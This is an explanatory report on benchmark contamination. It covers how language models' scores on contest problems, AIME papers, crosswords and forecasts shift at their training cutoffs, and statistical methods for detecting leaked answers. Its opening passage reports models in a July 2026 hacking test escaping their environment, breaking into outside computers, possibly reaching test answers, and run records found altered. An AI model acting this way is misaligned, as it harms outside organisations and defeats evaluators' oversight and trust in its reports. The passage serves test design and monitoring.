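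A system can find the answers during a test without searching the web. They may be in a settings file on the computer running the test or, as with the original Wordle, in the code of the puzzle's web page. The evaluator should keep the answers on a separate computer, grade the results after the run and read the record of what the system did.

Even a closed test environment can fail. In July 2026, models taking a test of hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into other organisations' computers. Their developer had deliberately relaxed the safety settings, and accounts differ on whether the models reached the test answers. Investigators also found that the records of the runs had been altered. This is an extreme case for a crossword test, but it means a system with strong hacking skills needs monitoring from outside its test environment.

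Acquired contamination depends on how each test is run, so the publisher of a puzzle set cannot guarantee that later scores will be free of it. Each score needs its own record of what tools and network access the system had and whether anyone checked how it used them.

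## What happens to scores at the training cutoff

A system that has memorised old puzzles should do worse on those published after its training cutoff. Since 2023, researchers have looked for this drop, mostly in programming and mathematics contests. In one comparison GPT-4's score fell by 70 percentage points, while in others scores hardly changed.

### GPT-4 on old and new programming problems

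The first reports were informal. In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, which had a stated training cutoff of September 2021. That month, Horace He posted on Twitter that the model had solved ten out of ten very easy Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones.

*Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators* (2023) made the same comparison more systematically with a later version of the model. On the easiest group of Codeforces problems, GPT-4's accuracy was 81.42% on those published before September 2021 and 11.73% on those published afterwards. Its accuracy on the older problems declined steadily as they got harder, while its accuracy on the newer ones was poor at every level of difficulty.

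Chance cannot explain a fall that large, but the newer problems might have been harder. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, therefore looked for a pattern that memorisation would produce but a change in difficulty would not. They tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had the same stated cutoff, on 6,738 Codeforces problems published before that cutoff and 1,378 published after it. They scored each problem by the share of test cases that the model's program passed. They also used 765 older and 72 newer problems from Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by programming, but required the models to give the answer directly.

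For each problem, Roberts and colleagues counted how often its name or number appeared in public code collections on GitHub. This was a rough measure of how many copies the models could have trained on. If *p* is the chance of passing a test case, their regression has the form

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × difficulty + *g* × log(GitHub mentions),

with separate values of *a*, *b* and *g* for older and newer problems. A positive *g* means that the model did better on widely copied problems than on others with the same difficulty rating.

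If the models learned from copies of the problems, the link between GitHub mentions and passing should disappear for problems published after the cutoff, because their copies appeared too late for training. Widely copied problems might instead be easier in some way that the rating misses, in which case they should be easier after the cutoff as well. The table gives the change in the odds of passing for each extra unit of log(GitHub mentions).

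| Model and source | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Codeforces | +4.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, Codeforces | +2.5% | +1.4% (could be chance) |
| GPT-4, Project Euler | +47.8% | no problems solved |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, Project Euler | +27.7% (could be chance) | no problems solved |

GPT-4's Codeforces results fit memorisation well. For problems newer than the training cutoff, the 95% interval for the link between GitHub presence and success runs from −1.4% to +1.4%, far below the figure for older problems. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the intervals for older and newer problems overlap, so the link may not have changed. Roberts and colleagues suggest that this model may have trained on more material from after its stated cutoff. On Project Euler, scores fell sharply, and neither model solved any of the 72 newer problems. Because those scores don't vary, the regression cannot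 show whether the link with GitHub disappeared.

The Codeforces effect is also small. A 4.5% increase in the odds raises a 50% chance of passing to 51.1%, while the Project Euler effect raises it to 59.6%. The intervals are probably too narrow, because the regression treats test cases as independent trials, even though test cases for the same problem tend to pass or fail together.

Two other checks gave less support to memorisation. Roberts and colleagues gave the models a problem's number and asked for its title, and found that GitHub mentions made no difference. When asked for the topic tags that Codeforces attaches to each problem, the models did worse on the widely copied problems, perhaps because people who copy a problem tend to leave out its tags. Harder problems also had lower pass rates on both sides of the cutoff, as they would if the models were working out solutions rather than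 recalling them.

### LeetCode and AtCoder in the same months

LiveCodeBench let researchers compare a model's results on two contest sites over the same period. For its first version, Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) collected 511 problems from May 2023 to May 2024, including 235 from LeetCode and 267 from AtCoder. They had 52 models each write ten programs per problem, and counted a program as correct only if it passed every test.

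DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter coding model, released in September 2023, did much worse on LeetCode problems published after August. The version without post-training scored about 60% on problems from May and about zero on those from September. GPT-4o's score began to fall in November 2023, its stated cutoff. Mistral's coding model, Codestral, solved 36.5% of problems up to January 2024 and 28.3% of later ones.

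AtCoder scores stayed roughly level for all the models, except perhaps in May and June, so the drop in the DeepSeek models' LeetCode scores was not simply due to contests getting harder everywhere. It could be that only LeetCode's problems became harder, but that would not easily explain why DeepSeek's scores fell in September and GPT-4o's in November.

Jain and colleagues found no drastic change in scores for GPT-4-Turbo, Gemini Pro, Mistral Large or the Claude 3 models. A change would not be expected for GPT-4-Turbo, because its stated cutoff was April 2023 and every problem in the collection came later. The Claude 3 result is more informative, because those models had a cutoff of August 2023 and could have been trained on the first three or four months of problems.

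Small drops could easily have gone unnoticed. LeetCode supplied about 18 problems a month, so a monthly score near 50% has a margin of error of about ±23 points. A ten-point drop would fall within that margin, though the DeepSeek fall is far outside it. Jain and colleagues ranked models using only the 349 problems published from September 2023 onwards.

### Using human scores to allow for difficulty

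Contestants' results show how much harder a mathematics competition was in one year than in another. Balunovic and colleagues used these results to compare models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. They assumed that a model should hold about the same rank among human contestants in both years.

Suppose that a score of 40% put a contestant in the top tenth in 2025, but that the same rank took 50% in 2024. A model that scores 40% on the 2025 paper should then get about 50% on the easier 2024 paper. If it gets 65%, it is 15 points above the expected line. In general, for a model that scores *x* in 2025 and *y* in 2024, the excess is

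*y* − *Q*₂₀₂₄(*F*₂₀₂₅(*x*)),

where *F*₂₀₂₅(*x*) is the share of contestants who scored *x* or less in 2025, and *Q*₂₀₂₄ gives the score at that same rank in 2024.

Many models scored 10 to 20 points above the line. QwQ-Preview-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, scored about 40 points above it, which Balunovic and colleagues took as a sign of extreme contamination. The excess was much smaller for the Harvard-MIT tournament, probably because it is less well known and its problems are less likely to be in training data.

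The method assumes that whatever makes an exam harder for people makes it equally hard for models. That may not hold if, for example, one exam has unusually many long calculations. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so a single model's score difference between two years has a margin of error of about ±25 points. Testing many models on the same 60 problems does not reduce that error much, because an oddity in one year's exam could raise all their scores. But it would not raise one model's score 20 points more than the rest, so QwQ's result is the most convincing. The true excess may be larger than the measured one, because earlier versions of some 2025 problems were already online.

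This comparison no longer works for the strongest models. GPT-5 scored 95% on the 2025 AIME, so even a perfect 2024 score would be only five points higher.

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compares models' forecasts of events before their training cutoffs, made under instructions to ignore what they knew, with genuine forecasts of later events. The models' average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.11 for the earlier events and 0.24 for the later ones. Human forecasters found the two sets of questions about equally hard, scoring 0.232 and 0.243. GPT-5.1's forecasts suddenly got worse at its cutoff, September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2's at its cutoff, January 2025.

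The same design would work for puzzles. An evaluator could choose two systems whose cutoffs are several months apart and a source that publishes how many people solved each puzzle. If each system's score fell at its own cutoff while the share of people solving the puzzles stayed level, harder puzzles would be an unlikely explanation for the drops.

### Further AIME comparisons from 2026

*Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) reports a test of one model with a July 2024 training cutoff. The model solved 58.5% of the AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 and 36.7% (11 of 30) of those from 2025. The paper attributes the gap to reasoning that never reached a conclusion. The model finished its reasoning on 62.0% of the older problems and 36.7% of the newer ones. When it finished, it was right 90.3% of the time on the older problems and every time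 on the newer ones.

These figures do not rule out memorisation, because a model that has partly memorised a solution may also finish sooner. On older problems where it failed to finish, the model still gave the right answer 6.6% of the time, and the paper suggests it may have memorised those answers. It gave no right answers on the 19 newer problems it failed to finish, but at a rate of 6.6% the chance of seeing none in 19 is about 27%.

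The length of a model's response can also suggest recall. In preliminary runs for *The Price of Thinking* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model on a low-effort setting answered two 2025 AIME problems correctly using about ten tokens each, which leaves no room for hidden reasoning. It used 755 and 1,627 tokens on the problems in the same positions in the 2026 contest. AIME problems generally get harder through the exam, so matching by position partly controls for difficulty. Two examples are very few, but the researchers treated them as a warning sign and moved to the 2026 contest.

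*Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) reports how many AIME problems two small models released in 2024 solved at least once in 4,096 attempts per problem. Mathstral-7B solved 25 of the 30 problems from 2024, 20 from 2025 and 23 from 2026. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 24, 21 and 21. Both models did best on the 2024 contest, the only one they could have trained on, but Mathstral's scores on the two later contests differ by three problems, so the lead may just reflect normal variation. The count is also a crude measure, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 4,096 random guesses would include the right one about 98% of the time.

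### Written proofs

A recalled answer is less useful when the task is to write a proof. For *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, experts graded three models' proofs from 0 to 7. The 145 problems came from six contests held between 2022 and 2025. Each model scored lower on problems published after its stated cutoff than on earlier ones.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Problems before / after | Mean score before / after | Drop | Drop without the Putnam |
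|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 June 2024 | 92 / 53 | 3.02 / 2.59 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 January 2025 | 116 / 29 | 2.73 / 1.72 | 1.01 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 1 July 2024 | 98 / 47 | 1.95 / 1.55 | 0.40 | 0.82 |

The last column, calculated here from the averages for each contest, shows how much the mix of contests affects the drop in scores. The models scored best on the Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates, and the collection has no Putnam problems from 2025. All 36 Putnam problems therefore count as old for Gemini, which makes its drop look larger. For DeepSeek-R1, the 2024 Putnam counts as new, which makes the drop look half as large.

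The results are erratic within single contests. In 6 of the 17 possible comparisons, the model did better on the newer problems. On the six problems from the 2025 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad, o3 averaged 5.2, up from 3.7 on that contest's older problems, while Gemini averaged 1.0, down from 3.1. Leaving out every year of that contest and the Putnam shrinks Gemini's drop to 0.45. The study calls Gemini's full drop significant, but with only 29 new problems, a few unlucky proofs could account for much of it.

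Those 29 problems are the only ones new to all three models by their stated cutoffs, and the stricter release-date rule leaves just the six from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The models' scores on that contest were lowest in 2025, but they had fallen every year since 2022, including years well before the cutoffs. That looks more like a gradual increase in difficulty, or fewer copies of the newer problems online, than a sudden change at the cutoff.

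### Tests that found no sharp change

*InteractBench* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 322 interactive programming problems, in which the model's program has to discover a hidden part of the input by sending a limited number of queries to a judging program. For six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, Li and colleagues averaged the scores on all problems from a given year onwards, then moved the starting year forward. The averages changed gradually, with no sudden fall.

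This method would blur a sudden fall in scores. Suppose a source published the same number of problems every year from 2016 to 2025, and a model solved 60% of those published through 2023 and 40% of the later ones. Its average would be 56% for problems from 2016 onwards, 53% from 2020, 50% from 2022, 47% from 2023 and 40% from 2024. The 20-point drop would appear as a gradual decline whose largest step is seven points. Li and colleagues also used calendar years for all six models instead of each model's own cutoff. Their result makes a very large drop unlikely but is little evidence for or against a moderate one.

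*ALE-Bench* (2025) used a better design for this purpose, plotting each model's results by contest date and marking that model's own training cutoff, or the release date for DeepSeek-R1. No model's results changed notably at the marked date. The contests ask for programs that find good solutions to hard optimisation problems, such as planning routes or schedules. These problems have no single correct answer to remember, and a model that had read old solutions would still have to write a competitive program.

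*ORQA* (2026) compared 15 models on questions about professional knowledge rather than puzzles. Fourteen did at least as well on questions whose source material came from after their cutoffs as on older ones, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored only 2.1 points lower. Professional knowledge changes slowly, so older training data may be enough to answer a question based on a new document. The newest models also had very few questions from after their cutoffs, with only three for GPT-5.4.

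Scores can fall steeply for reasons unrelated to a training cutoff. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) tracked models' contest ratings, which work like chess ratings. Over a few recent rounds, o4-mini-high fell from above 2300 to about 1900, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost nearly 600 points. The researchers thought a change in contest style might be one cause.

### Why the results differ

Scores drop most clearly on problems that many people have copied. Balunovic and colleagues found a larger excess on the AIME than on the less famous Harvard-MIT tournament, and GPT-4 did better on older Codeforces problems with more mentions on GitHub. Fame may also explain the difference between LeetCode and AtCoder. Many programmers practise on LeetCode for job interviews and post their solutions, so its problems probably appear more often in training data.

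Developers also choose different training data. On the same LeetCode problems, scores for DeepSeek's models fell sharply at the training cutoff, but Claude 3's did not. The score of DeepSeek's base model, which had no post-training, also fell, so the problems had probably entered during pre-training. Every later model built on that base model would then also build on training that included them.

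Stronger models should show smaller drops even if their training data are just as contaminated. By the formula in the first section, contamination adds less to a score when the system could have solved more of the leaked puzzles anyway. If half the older puzzles leaked and a system gets 90% of those right, contamination adds 40 points to its score if it could solve 10% on its own, but only 2.5 points if it could solve 85%. GPT-4 could solve few new Codeforces problems in 2023, so memorisation could raise its score a lot. Many of the models in the 2026 comparisons can solve most ordinary contest problems without memorisation.

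The size of the drop still varies among recent models. Sharma and colleagues tested nine of them on riddles and other puzzles. All nine scored lower on the newest puzzles than on those from 2020 or earlier, though for three of the models, even the newest puzzles were published before the stated training cutoff.

Most of these studies are too small to detect the modest drops that a strong model would show. Measuring a difference between two scores near 50% to within 5 points requires about 770 problems on each side of the cutoff. Of these studies, only the Codeforces comparison by Roberts and colleagues clearly had that many, and it tested two models from 2023.

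## What a drop at the cutoff does and does not prove

A system's score can drop at its training cutoff because it memorised older puzzles, because the newer puzzles are harder, or because it knows less about recent events. An evaluator cannot tell from the scores alone which of these happened, but can learn more by rewording the puzzles, looking for a sudden fall exactly at the cutoff, or comparing the system with one that could not have trained on any of the puzzles.

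### Three explanations for a drop

Besides memorisation, the most obvious explanation for a drop at the cutoff is that the newer puzzles are harder. Sharma and colleagues call the scores on their newest puzzles a useful but not decisive check, partly because a change in difficulty over time would look the same as memorisation.

Differences between publishers can also hide any effect of the date. In *Language Models are Crossword Solvers*, GPT-4 Turbo solved 61.6% of the new cryptic clues from the puzzle publisher Lovatts, but only 18.5% of the new ones from the *Guardian*. It solved 18.7% of older *Guardian* clues, so its accuracy on that newspaper's clues did not drop, give or take about five points. Comparing the old *Guardian* clues with the new Lovatts clues would have shown a rise of 43 points.

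Even if no answers to older puzzles leaked into its training data, a system can also do worse on newer puzzles because it lacks knowledge that a solver could fairly use. Suppose a crossword from April 2026 has a clue about who won an award in March. A system whose training data ended in December 2025 cannot know the winner, and neither could a person who had read no news since December.

Models' knowledge of events starts to thin even before the cutoff. *Time Awareness in Large Language Models* (Herel, Mikolov and colleagues, 2024) tested how well models could date more than 8,000 news events from 2018 to 2024. The models did worse on recent events, which Herel and colleagues attribute to thinner coverage in the training data. *TiEBe* (2025), a test of recall of notable events, found fairly stable accuracy for 2015 to 2022 and a clear drop for 2023 to 2025. The later period includes events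 after the models' cutoffs, so the drop combines weaker knowledge of events before the cutoff with no knowledge of events after it.

A self-contained logic puzzle hardly depends on such knowledge. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carl own a cat, a dog and a parrot, one each. Ann's pet has no fur, and Ben's is not the cat. Ann must have the parrot, Ben the dog and Carl the cat, and the reasoning is the same whether the puzzle appeared in 1990 or last week. Contest mathematics and most programming problems are similar.

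New crosswords mostly reuse old answers, as the Berkeley solver's test showed, so wholly new names can explain only a few points of a drop. Clues to old answers can also depend on recent news, but a cryptic clue includes wordplay, which gives the solver another way to find the answer.

The explanations predict different patterns:

| | Memorisation | Harder new puzzles | Less knowledge of recent events |
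|---|---|---|---|
| When scores fall | at each system's own cutoff | in the same months for every system | around each system's cutoff, usually gradually |
| People solving the same puzzles | no change | also do worse | no change |
| Reworded puzzles | smaller drop | drop remains | drop remains |
| Self-contained puzzles | drop possible | drop possible | little or no drop |

### Two kinds of question from the same papers

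*Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) studied how rewording affects a drop at the cutoff. It started from an earlier study that had used a language model to write questions from mathematics papers on arXiv, an online archive of research papers, and found no drop. This was odd because developers commonly train on arXiv, so the models' training data probably included many of the older papers.

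Zhang and colleagues repeated this on a larger scale. They collected 20,277 mathematics and physics papers from May 2023 to June 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini turned theorems from these papers into questions that had one definite answer and needed more than five steps of reasoning. A second model removed trivial and duplicate questions, and people then rejected 47 of the remaining 1,690, leaving 1,643 spread roughly evenly over the 26 months.

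One study tested eight models, two from each of four developers, with stated cutoffs between October 2023 and January 2025. In physics, all eight did better on questions from papers posted after their cutoffs. In mathematics, six did better and two did worse. Across the 16 comparisons, scores rose by an average of 2.19 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.61 to 3.78.

The interval is probably too narrow, because all the models answered the same questions, so a run of easy ones would have raised every score. Zhang and colleagues suggest that newer papers may contain more trivial results, which would make the later questions easier. If so, the rise could be hiding a small drop from memorisation.

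They then made fill-in-the-blank questions by removing five important terms from a paper's abstract, such as "symplectic" from "symplectic Schur process". Three of the eight models answered these questions for 400 of the papers. The table shows the change in score after each model's cutoff, in percentage points.

| Model | Model-written questions, mathematics | Model-written questions, physics | Fill-in-the-blank questions |
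|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | +1.6 | +3.7 | −0.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +1.5 | +5.1 | −2.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | +4.1 | +2.5 | −1.5 |

All three models did worse on the fill-in-the-blank questions after the cutoff, but with about 2,000 blanks, any one of these drops could be chance. Three other models had larger drops, of 3.5 to 5.3 points, on fill-in-the-blank questions from the earlier study's papers.

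Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models could recall an abstract's wording but did not recognise the same material after another model turned it into a new question. Weaker knowledge of recent material may explain part of the difference, since a new paper may use terms that were rare a year earlier.

### Rewriting contest problems and news questions

The same thing happened with LiveCodeBench, the programming test on which several models' scores had fallen around their cutoffs. Zhang and colleagues had o4-mini rewrite the 400 problems in the benchmark's first release. The new versions changed the names, setting and test values but kept the algorithm. For example, two numbers in an array that add up to a target became two weights in a list. GPT-4 and GPT-4o no longer showed a clear drop on the rewritten problems.

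This is evidence that the original drop wasn't caused by difficulty. Rewriting a problem doesn't change the algorithm it needs, so the drop should have remained if the newer problems were simply harder. The models more likely recognised the older problems by their wording. However, Zhang and colleagues judged the change from graphs and gave no figure for how much of the drop remained.

Rewriting questions can make them harder. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared original and paraphrased questions from four tests. On HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the right ending for a passage, even clean models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases. The added difficulty probably does not explain the LiveCodeBench result, because the drop would have remained if rewriting had made questions equally harder on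 both sides of the cutoff.

Xiao and Cheng also found that 47 public models ranked almost identically on the original and paraphrased questions. Contamination can therefore raise scores without changing the models' ranking much, as long as it affects them all about equally.

Rewording had a weaker effect on multiple-choice questions about news events listed on Wikipedia. GPT-4o mini scored 7.6 points lower on events after its cutoff with the original wording, and 5.0 points lower with new wording. GPT-3.5 Turbo's drop shrank from 2.7 points to 0.6, while GPT-4's 1.0-point drop became a 2.8-point rise. Some drop is expected here even without contamination, because a model's training data cannot cover events that happened after its training ended.

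### Forty papers known to be in the training data

Zhang and colleagues could not check what the commercial models had trained on, so they used OLMo 2, a model whose training data is public. They picked 40 arXiv papers from that data and made one question of each kind from every paper. They then applied influence functions, which estimate how much a model's answer would change if a particular document had counted slightly more during training.

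For each question, a sample of 10,000 training documents, including the 40 papers, was ranked. The correct paper came first for 31 of the 40 fill-in-the-blank questions but only 7 of the model-written ones. It was in the top three for all 40 fill-in-the-blank questions and 10 of the model-written ones.

A sentence copied from an abstract resembles the abstract, so a high rank does not prove that the model recalled the answer. The source ranked first for 7 model-written questions, far more than chance would give among 10,000 documents, so the link to the source had weakened but not disappeared.

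Zhang and colleagues warn that puzzles may be contaminated even when scores do not drop at the cutoff. This matters when evaluators reword old puzzles, as LiveBench does with some contest problems. Rewording may reduce the advantage from memorisation, but it also removes the drop that might have revealed the memorisation. A before-and-after comparison therefore needs the puzzles in their original wording.

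### Why scores alone cannot separate the causes

Keeping the original wording solves only part of the problem. Zhang and Stadie (2026) prove in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that no set of scores, however large, can separate skill, legitimate knowledge of a period and leaked answers without outside information. They study backtests, in which a model "forecasts" events that have already happened, but the core of the argument applies equally to puzzles.

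Let *g* be a puzzle's date relative to the cutoff, negative for older puzzles, and let *x* be its difficulty. Let *m* be the system's average error, *m*₀ the error it would make without leaked answers, and *L* the reduction in error due to leaks. Then

*m*(*x*, *g*) = *m*₀(*x*, *g*) − *L*(*x*, *g*),

where *L* is zero after the cutoff and zero or more before it.

The evaluator can measure *m* on both sides of the cutoff. *m* equals *m*₀ after the cutoff, because nothing has leaked, but before the cutoff the evaluator sees only the difference between *m*₀ and *L*. If a system gets 30% of the older puzzles wrong, there might have been no leaks, or it might have got 50% wrong if leaks had not given it the answers to another 20%. Testing it on more puzzles measures the 30% more precisely but does not separate *m*₀ from *L*.

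If errors run from 0 to 1, the average effect of leaks, *B*, can be anywhere in the range

0 ≤ *B* ≤ average of (1 − *m*) over the older puzzles.

For puzzles marked right or wrong, 1 − *m* is the score. If a system solves 70% of the older puzzles, leaked answers could account for none or all of that, whatever the system scores on the newer ones.

The range is so wide because the theorem allows honest performance to change over time in any way. An evaluator usually has some outside information of the kind the theorem requires. For example, recent knowledge should hardly matter for a logic puzzle, and the share of people who solve each puzzle can show whether difficulty has changed.

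Level scores can be as misleading as a drop. Suppose the older puzzles are harder, and that without leaks a system would solve 50% of them and 60% of the newer ones. If leaks add ten points to the older score, the system will get 60% on both. The level *Guardian* scores are therefore weak evidence against contamination. *ReasoningWeekly* (2025), a test made of weekly word puzzles, found no significant difference between puzzles from before and after December 2024, but this is weak evidence for the same reason. With only one new puzzle a week, the test could also have missed a moderate drop.

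### A gap that memorisation cannot explain

Zhang and Stadie also showed that the usual comparison can give a false alarm. They took 1,646 yes-or-no forecasting questions and scored each model by how much its Brier score improved on a human crowd's forecast. They tested five models, each only on questions whose outcomes became known at least 30 days after its stated cutoff, so none could have trained on the outcomes. They then split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half.

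Four of the five systems did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. An evaluator who mistook the midpoint for the cutoff would have suspected contamination in all four.

When Zhang and Stadie tested every model only on questions resolved between March and July 2026, the gaps shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant. They attribute the original gaps to knowledge that grows stale as questions move further from the cutoff. A change in the questions between 2025 and 2026 could also explain those gaps, but memorisation could not if the stated cutoffs are right.

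### Looking for a jump at the cutoff

One remedy uses the exact date of the cutoff. Honest performance should change gradually from month to month, whereas memorisation stops at the cutoff. A sudden fall there is therefore evidence of leaked answers. Statisticians call this method regression discontinuity, and it works as follows:

1. Collect puzzles from one source, covering several months on each side of the system's known cutoff.
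2. Fit one trend line to the scores before the cutoff and another to the scores after it.
3. Extend both lines to the cutoff and measure the gap between them.
4. Repeat the calculation at dates when no cutoff occurred. If it finds similar jumps there, the one at the cutoff means little.
5. Move the assumed cutoff by a month and change the number of months included, to see whether the result holds.

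In terms of errors, the jump is

*J* = *m* just after the cutoff − *m* just before it = *L* just before it.

Suppose a system's score falls by one point a month for reasons unrelated to leaks. The line for older puzzles reaches 62% at the cutoff, and the line for newer ones starts at 55%, a drop of 7 points. The average scores for the year before and the year after would be 68% and 49%, so comparing these averages would give a drop of 19 points, 12 of them from the gradual decline.

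The drop at the cutoff measures only leaks of puzzles published near that date. A puzzle published a month before the cutoff has had little time to spread online, so the drop may be small even if the system memorised thousands of older puzzles. The method also needs a single, well-documented cutoff. If data collection ends in stages, as it did for GPT-6 Astra, leaks may decline gradually and produce no single sharp drop.

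Topical crosswords may violate the assumption of gradual change. A model's knowledge of the news can end abruptly, as Claude Sonnet 4's did, so its scores on crosswords full of current names could drop sharply at the cutoff even if no clues leaked. The method is therefore safer for self-contained puzzles.

### Subtracting the change in a clean model

The other remedy uses a second model to estimate how much the score would have dropped without leaks. The evaluator gives both models the same puzzles, measures how far each one's score falls, and subtracts one fall from the other. This is called difference-in-differences. Here is an example with invented scores:

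| | Older puzzles | Newer puzzles | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| System under test | 70% | 58% | 12 points |
| Clean comparison model | 50% | 43% | 7 points |

The comparison model never trained on any of the puzzles, so its 7-point drop must have a cause other than leaks, such as the newer puzzles being harder. If the same cause lowered the tested system's score by 7 points, leaks account for an estimated 5 points of its 12-point drop. Without leaks, the system would have scored about 65% on the older puzzles.

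Subtracting the comparison model's drop from the tested model's drop is fair only if the comparison model hasn't trained on either group of puzzles. Its training must therefore have ended before the oldest puzzle appeared. Both models must also answer the same mix of puzzles. The subtraction assumes that, without leaks, both scores would have fallen by the same number of points. The models can differ in ability, because the subtraction removes any constant difference between their scores.

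The hardest requirement to meet is that, without leaks, both scores would fall by the same number of points. In the example, the comparison model lost 7 of its 50 points, or 14% of its score. If the system under test would also have lost 14% of its score, it would have fallen from 70% to about 60%. Leaks would then account for only about 2 points of its drop instead of 5. The evaluator should try both calculations and be wary if the conclusion depends on which one is used.

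A weak comparison model usually makes the leaks look too large. If it solves only 5% of the older puzzles, its score can't fall by more than 5 points, however much harder the newer ones are. Zhang and Stadie tested this with Qwen3.5-35B, whose simple gap between older and newer forecasting questions was 0.060. When they subtracted the change in GPT-5, which they had chosen as a good match, 0.020 remained. When they subtracted the change in the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.055 remained. None of these three figures was statistically significant.

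Topical clues can also distort the comparison with a clean model. The clean model has an older cutoff, so its training data covers little of the news behind either group of puzzles. The tested system's training data covers the news behind the older group but not the newer one. Its score would therefore fall further than the clean model's even without leaks, and subtracting the clean model's drop would leave a difference that looks like contamination.

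An evaluator can test part of the assumption on puzzles that appeared after both models' cutoffs. Neither model can have memorised these, so if the assumption holds, their scores should rise and fall together. Repeating the subtraction with several comparison models also helps.

Models too old to have trained on a given test may be hard to find. Xiao and Cheng looked at 12 models and 11 tests and found no such model for 9 of the tests. In a larger group of 69 models, the few uncontaminated ones were old and weak. The estimated effect of contamination on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was positive or negative depending on how the questions were averaged.

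Archived results can be used instead. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5's backtest with forecasts that two related models had made before the outcomes were known. GPT-5.5's advantage fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, a larger jump than any they found at dates without a cutoff. Only 60 questions came from before the cutoff, so the size of the effect is uncertain. An evaluator could build the same kind of record by testing systems on each puzzle the day it appears and keeping the results.

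### A test with planted leaks

Zhang and Stadie checked their methods on leaks they had created. They trained two copies of a Qwen model on the same background text, mixed with news-style articles about 988 forecasting questions. Only one copy's articles stated the outcomes. The number of articles for each question ranged from 0 to 64.

The copy that had read the outcomes gained nothing on questions with no articles. Its advantage grew with the number of articles and reached 0.063 on the Brier scale with 64 articles. At the planted cutoff, its score fell by 0.052 and the clean copy's fell by 0.012, so the method detected the leak.

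However, the jump was about twice the true average benefit of 0.024, partly because 83% of the leaked outcomes were "no" and the model had learned to lean towards "no" on every question. This lean barely hurt its score before the cutoff but lowered it afterwards. A jump can therefore reveal a leak without accurately measuring how much the leak helped.

### The jumps on LiveCodeBench

Zhang and Stadie tested the two remedies together on real contamination, using LiveCodeBench's public results for many models. They compared each model's scores on problems from the 160 days before and after a given date, then subtracted the change in models whose cutoffs came after the latest problem. Those models may have trained on any of the problems, but they had no cutoff at the dates being tested, so their scores could show whether the problems themselves had become harder.

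GPT-4o had a jump of 9.0 percentage points at its own cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had one of 9.5 at its own, meaning that each lost that much relative to the comparison models. The table gives the jumps in points at all six dates tested. Only the two in bold are statistically significant.

| Model and cutoff | Oct 2023 | Apr 2024 | May 2024 | Jul 2024 | Sep 2024 | Dec 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
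| GPT-4o, October 2023 | **+9.0** | −5.0 | −4.8 | −5.6 | −0.6 | −2.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, April 2024 | +1.7 | **+9.5** | +6.9 | −1.4 | −1.9 | +12.8 |

Claude's largest figure, for December 2024, is very uncertain because the problems ran out before the end of the 160 days. Its April result is also less secure than GPT-4o's. When Zhang and Stadie compared only problems of similar difficulty, Claude's jump shrank to 7.9 points and fell just short of significance, while GPT-4o's barely changed. GPT-4o's jump was also similar whichever comparison model they used.

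GPT-4o's drop on these problems also disappeared when Zhang, Dev and colleagues reworded them. Harder problems would not explain either result, and programming contests depend little on recent news, so memorisation is the best explanation for GPT-4o's drop.

The 9 points apply only to problems from around the cutoff. To correct GPT-4o's whole score, Zhang and Stadie tried comparing it with the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which they believed had not trained on any of the problems. This gave estimates of 14.5 to 16.8 points, but they did not use them because the two models' scores had risen and fallen at different times.

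The combined method did not clearly detect leaked answers in four newer models with 2024 cutoffs. GPT-5's result was −11.9 points, which leaked answers cannot explain. The comparison models had improved more than GPT-5 on the newer problems, so the assumption that their scores would change equally did not hold.

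## A worked case: riddles and ciphers from Puzzling Stack Exchange

Puzzling-Bench, a test built by Sharma and colleagues, takes its puzzles from Puzzling Stack Exchange, a site where people post riddles, ciphers and logic puzzles for others to solve. It has 23,777 dated puzzles, but the check for a drop in scores at the cutoff uses only 56 new ones. All nine models scored lower on those 56 than on puzzles from 2020 or earlier, but the sample is too small to show why.

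### From 23,777 puzzles to 56

Sharma and colleagues started with a copy of the site's archive dated 30 June 2026, which contained 30,526 questions going back to May 2014. They removed 2,694 that moderators had closed and 4,054 whose posters had never accepted an answer. They also removed one whose accepted answer was missing from the archive. Posters on this site normally know the solution in advance, so an accepted answer is usually correct.

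They then drew a line at 1 May 2026 and applied two more filters to get puzzles that were easy to present and grade.

| Puzzles remaining | Whole archive | Posted from 1 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Not closed, with an accepted answer | 23,777 | 254 |
| No image in the question or answer | 14,375 | 85 |
| Short question and short answer | 9,508 | 56 |

The length filter allowed questions of up to 4,000 characters and answers of up to 100, and kept about two-thirds of the puzzles in each column. The image filter kept 60% of the whole archive but only a third of the new puzzles. People evidently post more picture puzzles than they used to, so the text puzzles may have changed as well.

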